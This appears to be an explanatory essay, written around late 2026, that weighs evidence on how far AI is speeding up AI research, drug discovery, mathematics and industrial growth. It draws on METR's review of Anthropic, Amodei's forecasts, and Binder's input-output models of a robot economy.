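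The rise probably reflects something real, but the levels are hard to believe. Developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell a slowdown from a speed-up even after finishing the work. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance of AI greatly speeding up research well before automating it completely.

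Spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) is harder to exaggerate. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that their daily cost for the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth having, but their cost doesn't measure how much they speed up research.

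### The share of the work and the speed of the whole

Research has bottleneck tasks too. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it as Claude has written more of the company's code and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

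AI can therefore do a large share of the work while speeding it up only modestly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas was at AL5.

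Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check it. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't measure how fast research is going. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did all of that work instantly, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If the people this freed moved to the remaining tasks, research would go about 1.8 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as the sheds example in the previous section. Claude's help with the remaining tasks would increase the speedup, and time spent checking its work would reduce it.

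Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was lower than its staff's answers might suggest. The company judged in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

That estimate already looks out of date. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, with access to staff and results from unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that the pace on well-specified tasks was about twice the old one. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)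 reports.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. That would put AI's contribution at roughly a 1.7-fold speed-up, far below the 12-fold gain that staff reported for themselves. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity is not the same as a company's pace.

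Research itself may have sped up by more than the index did. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training computing grows four- or five-fold, so algorithms account for only about 40% of ordinary progress. If computing kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have had to improve about three times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. Either a shortage of experiments did not tightly limit research, or the index exaggerates the change.

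METR accepts that the index may overstate the speed-up. It covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material from the report, also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too.

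Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics at other AI companies objected to the missing data. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, or others who shared his doubts, pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' abilities. This makes it harder to credit software alone for the models' progress, though it doesn't directly contradict METR, whose claim concerns the computing used to train models. A company can also spend on computing for experiments and for running AI researchers.

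The acceleration is also much harder to see from outside. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic previously estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

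### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling of research speed is consistent with either of the worked cases. AI assistance could double the pace of research once, with diminishing returns then slowly bringing it back down. In work published before METR's visit to Anthropic ended, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress probably would not yet keep accelerating without further growth in human staff or computing.

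Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past models, each extra point on the index has taken roughly 15% more training computing, and they assume that a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency would also raise the score by one point. They put the long-run return to research at 1, so 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

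One estimate of the actual productivity gain per point compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported is accurate, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive.

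The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers speed up only part of research, so the true figure is probably below 9%. The threshold of 15% is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the same formula puts the threshold at about 7%, and the conclusion reverses. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

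An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. In October, Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold increase in productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored at most about five points higher than Mythos 5. Both figures come from casual polls, so the comparison is mainly a reason to collect better data.

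In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for his early optimism about solar power, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The central figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement produces less acceleration than the one before, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's findings weaken the last argument but not the others, because a company can speed up while its returns are diminishing.

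His follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concerns $\lambda$. Models that predict an explosion often assume that many copies of an AI working in parallel amount to a much more powerful researcher. Naam compares this assumption with experiments on groups of AI agents. He finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. If AI research needs a series of hard insights, this implies a low $\lambda$. With $\phi=0.5$, any $\lambda$ below 0.5 makes progress slow down even after full automation. Naam admits that the experimental data are thin, and going from small groups of today's agents to a billion is a large extrapolation.

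The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within about three years from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem. In his view, both fields have many easy gains for a researcher with enormous persistence. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare finding such gains to picking apples. In their model, an AI working alone quickly picks the fruit it can reach and then makes little progress. Patel's argument is a good reason to expect a burst of progress. Whether that continues depends on whether each new AI can find improvements that were too hard for the last one, and AI's progress in mathematics doesn't tell us whether it can.

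METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would pose major obstacles over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the evaluation.

### Progress in AI research and progress elsewhere

A self-sustaining loop could still be narrow, because it only needs the skills that make AI more efficient, such as writing fast code and running well-defined tests, where a computer can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that raise output across the economy. AI could become extremely good at software and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work, and economic growth would then accelerate much less than AI research.

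Even within AI research, the feedback loop may cover only some of the work. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, however large the improvement. Some improvements also have low limits. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, using the chip better can at most double the software's speed. In both cases, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other parts.

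Whether AI progress is narrow or broad may depend on data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI companies can produce almost unlimited training material for mathematics and coding, because a model writes the problems, a computer checks the answers, and the company keeps the correct ones. Work in most jobs can't be checked this way. To learn those jobs quickly, AI would probably need algorithms that learn much more from each example, as people do. If an automated research system found such algorithms, narrow progress could become broad quite suddenly.

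Revenue can also keep the loop going, because better AI earns more money to spend on chips and data. Tom Davidson and others have modelled wider loops that include chip-making and factories. These respond more slowly than software, but they could relieve the shortage of computing power that might otherwise stop the software loop.

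## How far AI can speed up the experimental sciences

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so researchers can test many ideas within days. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and doctors have to wait to see whether patients get better. How much AI can speed up these sciences depends on how much of this waiting it can remove or work around.

### From an idea to a medicine

Suppose a biologist suspects that blocking a certain protein would slow a lung disease. Turning this idea into a medicine takes roughly six steps:

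| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Reading the literature, connecting distant findings | Measurements nobody has made yet |
| Design | Choosing molecules, planning experiments | Making or ordering materials |
| Experiment | Directing laboratory robots, skipping tests that would probably fail | Cell cultures (days or weeks), animal studies (months or more) |
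| Analysis | Nearly all of it | Repeating experiments to confirm a result |
| Clinical trial | Finding suitable patients, choosing doses | Watching patients, often for years |
| Approval and use | Preparing documents | Regulators' decisions, manufacturing, training doctors |

The waiting times for cells, animals and patients come from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran Anthropic.

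Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years before clinical trials and seven in them. If AI made the work before trials instant, development would still take seven years, so it would be only 1.43 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the total to one year, which would require shortening the trials too.

But the time one drug takes is different from the number of drugs that arrive each year. Suppose that 100 candidates enter trials every year and 10% of them succeed:

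| | Time for one drug | New drugs a year, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 years | 10 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 7 years | 10 |
| The success rate also doubles | 7 years | 20 |
| Five times as many candidates also enter trials | 7 years | 100 |
| Trials also shrink to one year | 1 year | 100 |

Instant discovery would bring each drug to market three years sooner, but it would not raise the number of new drugs per year in the long run unless researchers used the time saved to start more projects. Better drug candidates and more parallel projects can raise that number tenfold, even if every drug still spends seven years in trials.

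Running more projects in parallel takes more patients, hospitals and money. Shorter trials make this easier because fewer are under way at once. If every trial ran its full length, 700 would be under way at any time today, and 3,500 with five times as many candidates. If each trial took one year, the larger number of candidates would need only 500 trials at a time.

The delay still affects how many new drugs would arrive by 2050. If in 2030 AI made all the improvements in the table except shorter trials, the extra drugs would start to arrive in 2037. There would be about 1,370 new drugs between 2030 and 2050 instead of 200, as many as would ordinarily take 137 years. If the same AI arrived in 2040, the total for the same period would be 470.

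These totals assume that the projects are independent. If a drug needs three attempts, each building on the results of the last trial, instant discovery only cuts the wait from 30 years to 21. Running more attempts in parallel wouldn't help if nobody can design the second without the results of the first.

Simulation could replace some of the experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has already done so for one kind of measurement. Problems that once took months now take hours, according to AI Frontiers. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the system, as calling it the equivalent of a billion years of PhD time done in one year. Yet AI Frontiers also says that drug approval timelines have not shortened. Saving a great deal of time at one step can leave the total time about the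 same. AlphaFold also learned from a large collection of protein structures measured in laboratories, and no comparable collection exists for how whole patients respond to new drugs.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei expects much more than a 1.43-fold gain. He predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarizes the hoped-for results as preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

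Amodei's timeline starts when powerful AI exists, which he thought in 2024 could be as early as 2026. He pictures it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would do everything biologists do, including running experiments through robots or human assistants. He thinks people underestimate AI in biology because they see it only as a way to analyse data, when it could also work out how to get better data.

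He also lists what would hold such an AI back:

- the speed of the physical world, such as how fast cells grow;
- a shortage of good data, since most biological measurements are noisy and miss a great deal;
- the intrinsic complexity of systems such as human metabolism;
- human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

Only the last of these limits is absolute. Amodei expects the others to restrict AI severely at first, but he expects AI to find ways around them over time. For instance, AI might develop a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals.

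His prediction depends on a small number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. He estimates that there is about one major discovery like this a year, and that together they arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, because they seem to be limited by a shortage of cleverness. The same few people often make several of them, many began as cheap side projects, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

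The CRISPR example is good evidence that experiments were not the only thing holding biology back. But it's easy to see in hindsight which neglected observation was worth pursuing, and an AI would have to pick it out from thousands that lead nowhere. Repeated success by the same people may reflect better laboratories and funding as well as talent.

Amodei's estimate also depends on the rest of biology keeping up. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and AI makes them ten times as fast, while everything else stays at its old speed. If the two halves add up, progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth of progress, at the low end of his range. If each half needs the other, as tasks do at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, progress is only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine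 follows from the major discoveries, which may be true over decades but is less obvious over five years.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei doesn't expect AI to produce a hundred years of scientific progress in one year, because experiments take time and scientists have to repeat some of them to learn things they can't deduce. But he is open to the idea that AI could produce 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years.

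Amodei argues that most clinical trials are slow because most drugs barely work. A trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large, so a drug that extends life by a few months requires a huge study. Regulators approve treatments faster when they work very well. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He thinks a drug could realistically go from start to finish in about one year.

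The vaccines show that trials can be much shorter than seven years, but the conditions were unusual. So many people were catching the disease that researchers could soon compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated, and governments had paid for factories before the results came in. Testing a strong drug against Alzheimer's would take fewer patients than testing a weak one, but a prevention trial would still have to wait for people to become ill. Trials of drugs against ageing would have to wait decades, as Amodei acknowledges. He hopes that better cell and animal models, or simulations, will predict the long-term effects.

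Some people who expect fast progress think Amodei is too cautious. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating his tenfold speed-up as a ceiling, but finding and testing a way around each bottleneck would still take time.

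The official projections for 2050 assume an ageing population and growing health costs. Amodei expects better health to drastically change the ratio of workers to retired people, which would ease both problems if he is right. But a compressed century of biology wouldn't be enough for explosive growth, because the world would still need far more factories, houses and energy before output could grow by 30% a year.

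### More papers and slower progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), argue that AI could slow science down. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed.

The measures they cite include:

- **Disruptive papers.** These are papers that later work cites without also citing what came before them. Their share of all papers has fallen, and the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant.
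- **Nobel prizes.** In 1970, about 90% of prizewinning discoveries had appeared in the previous 20 years. By 2015 it was 50%.
- **Scientists' own judgement.** When asked to compare Nobel-winning work from different decades between the 1910s and the 1980s, scientists rated the earlier work about as important as the later, despite the enormous growth in researchers and funding.

Each of these is imperfect; the first, for example, counts AlphaFold as not disruptive. But they are consistent with the previous section's finding that each researcher now produces less progress than before.

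Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the sheer number of papers is part of the cause. When there are too many to read, scientists stick to the famous ones and overlook unfamiliar ideas. Universities reward people for publishing often, which makes risky projects bad for a career. AI makes papers easier to write, which they compare to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the toll booth.

They also expect more errors. Even before generative AI, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

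AI could also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory by improving its predictions. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well by adding small circles to their paths, and better predictions alone would never have led them to put the Sun there instead. In one experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million orbits predicted them accurately without learning the law of gravity.

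This account of how AI could waste scientists' time is convincing, but it is weaker as a forecast for 2050. If progress slowed because ideas got harder to find, more research effort would help, whether it came from people or machines. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that explanation for science as a whole because new fields keep opening up with easy discoveries of their own, but their evidence doesn't show that overproduction caused the slowdown instead. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that their essay is about AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the predictions they are responding to are about far more capable systems. An AI that could read every paper and check every calculation would remove two of the problems they describe.

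Economic growth also depends less on human understanding than science does. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in fields such as weather forecasting and making new materials, a useful result can matter more than an explanation. They put pure mathematics at the other extreme, because its only goal is explanation.

### Mathematics, a field without experiments

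In mathematics, AI doesn't have to wait for cells or patients, so the field gives some idea of what happens when thinking is the main limit on progress. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result on average. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions to 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried.

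If correct, some of the results are major. One is that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had long failed to rule them out. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had expected a result this strong without a proof of the whole hypothesis.

A computer can check a proof once someone has translated it into a formal language called Lean. Leech and colleagues report complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. It also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results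 to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even when Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from a formal statement, a person still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper's.

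Understanding of the AI-generated proofs lags further behind. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reviewed thirty of the manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified. Another mathematician told a colleague that if he had received one of the papers as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that in November, five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. They had checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully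 understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

So both sides can cite mathematics as evidence. Results now appear faster than people can read them, as Narayanan and Kapoor feared. But Amodei's claim about scarce talent also looks more plausible. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

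Checking proofs is also getting much faster. In early September, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. By 9 November, it said the same work took 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast. If that continues, checking correctness will soon stop being a bottleneck in mathematics, though understanding may remain one.

Few of these results have any obvious economic use. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work, and Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the zeta function result. One possible exception is a method for multiplying very large grids of numbers, which OpenAI published on 24 November and says is the fastest possible. Multiplying grids of numbers takes up much of the computing in AI. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that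 OpenAI has formalised the main claims in Lean, but that the practical benefit depends on how well the method runs on real hardware. Earlier record-setting methods save time only on grids far larger than anyone uses.

### Results from laboratories and clinics

The evidence from experimental science is much thinner. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had done much of the slow work before the AI became involved. Claude may still have contributed something important, but we can't tell from this case how much AI speeds up discovery from start to finish.

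Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without help from AI, and found no significant effect on the main outcome. The models dated from mid-2025 and the participants were beginners, so the result is weak evidence about what experienced biologists can do with the models of late 2026. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model that answers questions well will make people better at laboratory work.

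Clinical trials of AI-designed drugs test Amodei's claim more directly. One such drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with generative AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Rentosertib still needs larger and longer trials to show that it works, so AI has not yet removed the slowest step in its development.

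No broad measure of scientific progress has clearly turned upward. In May 2026 AI Frontiers reported no obvious change in patents per researcher in the United States and said that papers were still becoming less disruptive. It gave no data for either claim, and both predate the autumn's mathematical results. The number of papers is rising, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is a poor measure of progress.

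It is too early for drug approvals to show much of AI's effect. On the ten-year schedule above, a drug project that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would finish in late 2032. Even if discovery were instant, it would finish in late 2029. This delay also makes it hard for optimists to prove their case before the end of the decade.

Other measures should change sooner. AI Frontiers suggests tracking the time from a project's start to its first patent filing, the share of drugs that succeed in trials, and whether research output grows with computing power instead of with the number of researchers. That last change may already have happened in mathematics. In biology, a sustained rise in early trial success would be more convincing than any single discovery, because it would mean AI was producing better drug candidates as well as more of them.

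## Factories, robots and power supply

Even if AI quickly finds a better drug or battery, someone still has to build the factory that makes it. Trammell and Korinek reviewed growth models of a world in which machines do essentially all work. They found that automating production would dramatically raise growth on its own, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough by itself. The fastest forecasts for 2050 therefore depend on more factories and robots as well as better software.

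### From better software to more chip factories

Tom Davidson's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three loops through which AI could produce more AI:

- In the software loop, AI improves the programs that run on existing chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, so each new chip does more computing.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which make more chips.

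A software improvement can reach every data centre within days, but a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips. A new chip factory needs a building, machines and raw materials. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra pointed out that other machines build the machines in chip factories, and so on down to the raw materials. She thinks that because software would be automated first, people rarely discuss how hard it would be to automate this chain of production.

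The production loop would start later, but the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why in Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* A copy of a factory makes as much as the original without any new ideas, whereas each software improvement may be harder to find than the last.

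### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, set out how physical production could speed up once AI can do all cognitive work:

1. AI directs human workers, who still do the manual jobs. Physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With today's physical technology, the whole stock could copy itself about once a year.
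3. Nanotechnology takes over. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times of about a week.

One way to estimate the speed of the second stage is to calculate how soon a robot earns back its price. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and returns 200% a year, so it pays for itself in about six months. If its owner spent all the earnings on more robots, their number would double at least that fast, and outside investment could speed this up. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would earn about $263,000 a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

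These figures explain why investors would want robots, but they are little help in estimating how fast the economy could double. A welding robot needs steel to weld, a factory to stand in and electricity. Its work is also worth a human wage only while human workers set the price of labor, and a few hundred million robots would push that price down.

The third stage relies partly on a comparison with biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if useful robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies, industry might expand at a similar pace. Living things show that matter can copy itself quickly, but fruit flies are weak evidence about factories because they don't have to smelt metal or make products for others.

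### How fast an economy of machines grows

Suppose machines do all the work and technology stands still. Output then grows as fast as the stock of capital, meaning machines, robots and buildings:

$$g=s\frac{Y}{K}-\delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of output that people invest, $Y/K$ is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

If people invest 22% of output, capital is worth three years' output and 5% of it wears out each year, growth is

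$$0.22\times\tfrac13-0.05\approx 2.3\%$$

If they invest 40%, capital earns back its cost in a year and 10% wears out, growth is

$$0.40\times1-0.10=30\%$$

Full automation alone therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. The first economy could automate every job and still grow at 2.3%. Even if it invested all its output, it would grow at only 28%. To grow faster than that, it needs capital that pays for itself sooner. Korinek and Suh's 18% fits the same formula if people invest 56% of output.

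Automation keeps $Y/K$ from falling as capital grows, because investment can then add workers too. Suppose the first economy doubled its capital with the same human workforce, and capital accounted for 30% of production. Output would rise by only about 23%, $Y/K$ would fall from 0.33 to about 0.21, and investing 22% of output would no longer replace the capital that wears out. The two sides disagree about how large $Y/K$ could be in a fully automated economy.

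### Whether capital could repay itself in a year

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates this from US government records. The details are in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The method has four steps:

1. Input-output tables for 2017 record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other industry for each dollar of output.
2. Other tables record the buildings and equipment each industry uses, and how fast they wear out.
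3. Binder replaces every worker with computing power and, for physical jobs, a $30,000 robot.
4. He then calculates the mix of industries that grows fastest if they reinvest everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this.

Construction makes up 19.5% of output in the resulting economy, up from 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, up from 1.1%. There are few shops or hospitals. Robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output, so a robot's six-week payback has little effect on the total.

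The table converts Binder's rates into yearly growth. Each row adds another cost to the rows above it.

| | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 84% | 134% | 297% |
| Robots and computing cost money | 75% | 120% | 253% |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 67% | 101% | 232% |
| New equipment takes one month to start work, buildings six | 57% | 80% | 159% |
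| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% | 77% |

In the last row, growth at today's operating hours falls just short of the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. The least certain input is how much people would consume. Binder thinks competition between firms and countries would push investment up, since anyone who invested less would soon fall far behind.

These rates measure growth in physical output, and GDP could grow much more slowly as machines and materials become cheap. Someone who expects steel production to double every year and someone who doubts that GDP will grow 30% a year might therefore both be right.

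The method's inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That was a much easier problem, because the US economy was broadly the same kind of economy in both years. Binder applies the tables to an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share, and assumes that every industry could keep its 2017 methods at that scale.

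He also thinks the estimate is too low in some ways. Factories with no people in them could run without much of today's equipment, and builders could choose cheap capital that wears out sooner. With changes like these, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, before subtracting any output that is consumed.

Binder concludes that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That goes a little too far, because growth could also stay slow if people chose to invest little or governments limited construction. Still, if robots really could do all the work, someone who expected 2% growth would have to find an error of more than a factor of ten in these numbers.

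### Why the first doubling takes longest

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast immediately. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest route from the current US economy to the fast-growing one without letting anyone's consumption fall. On this route, machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and expanding them takes a lot of capital.

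He treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything needs energy. If people invest half of output and new capital takes half a year to start operating, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

These delays greatly affect how large output could be in 2050. If output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years each time after that, full automation in 2035 would lead to about 50-fold growth by 2050. Growth by 2050 would be about 11-fold if full automation arrived in 2040, and 2.5-fold if it arrived in 2045.

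Binder's model also makes Davidson and Hadshar's first stage look optimistic. They expect people directed by AI to raise physical output tenfold within a few years, while robots in Binder's model take more than six years to quadruple the electricity supply. The two estimates are compatible only if AI gets far more out of existing equipment and energy, which Binder doesn't allow for. Better management would surely help, but a tenfold gain is a lot to expect from it.

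Cotra forecasts that AI could close the full production loop within a year or two of outclassing human experts. That milestone would come before any large effect on the economy, because the loop could still be tiny when it closes. In a simplified version of Binder's model, the whole economy's output would double in about twelve years if investors put 0.1% of GDP a year into a self-reproducing robot sector, and in about five years if they put in 13%.

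Even so, one year seems too short. Most factories take one to two years to build, and some specialised equipment takes more than a year to arrive. But Cotra assumes weaker AI will have changed the economy a great deal by then, which means much of the machinery might already exist. A couple of years would be fast but easier to believe.

### Chips, metals, energy and permits

According to Cotra, people who expect fast growth think specific bottlenecks might slow growth from a peak of 1,000% a year, but are "not reasons to think that 2% is where the ceiling is". Binder's model is one way to check this. The table starts with his model economy, which runs its plants day and night and reinvests everything, then adds one obstacle at a time.

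| Obstacle | Growth of physical output a year |
|---|---|
| None beyond the cost of robots and computing | 120% |
| Poorer ores make metals and minerals harder to extract | about 116% |
| Oil and gas cost five times as much | 79% |
| All power comes from nuclear plants | 65% |
| All power comes from solar panels with four hours of batteries | 57% |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 58% |
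| Buildings are delayed by two years and equipment by six months | 58% |
| All mining and drilling needs twenty times as much capital | 18% |

None of these brings growth anywhere near 2%, though several at once, with half of output going to consumption, could bring it below 30%.

Metals matter little because mining is only about 1% of output. However, a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that extracting gold and silver from common rock in the amounts we now mine would cost more than the economy's entire output. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but both are important in electronics, and Binder's broad industry categories could hide such a problem.

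Energy is a more serious limit. Making four times as much capital by today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. Solar power avoids both problems but requires a lot of capital. The solar row is also too optimistic because it assumes four hours of batteries, which Binder accepts is not enough for reliable supply.

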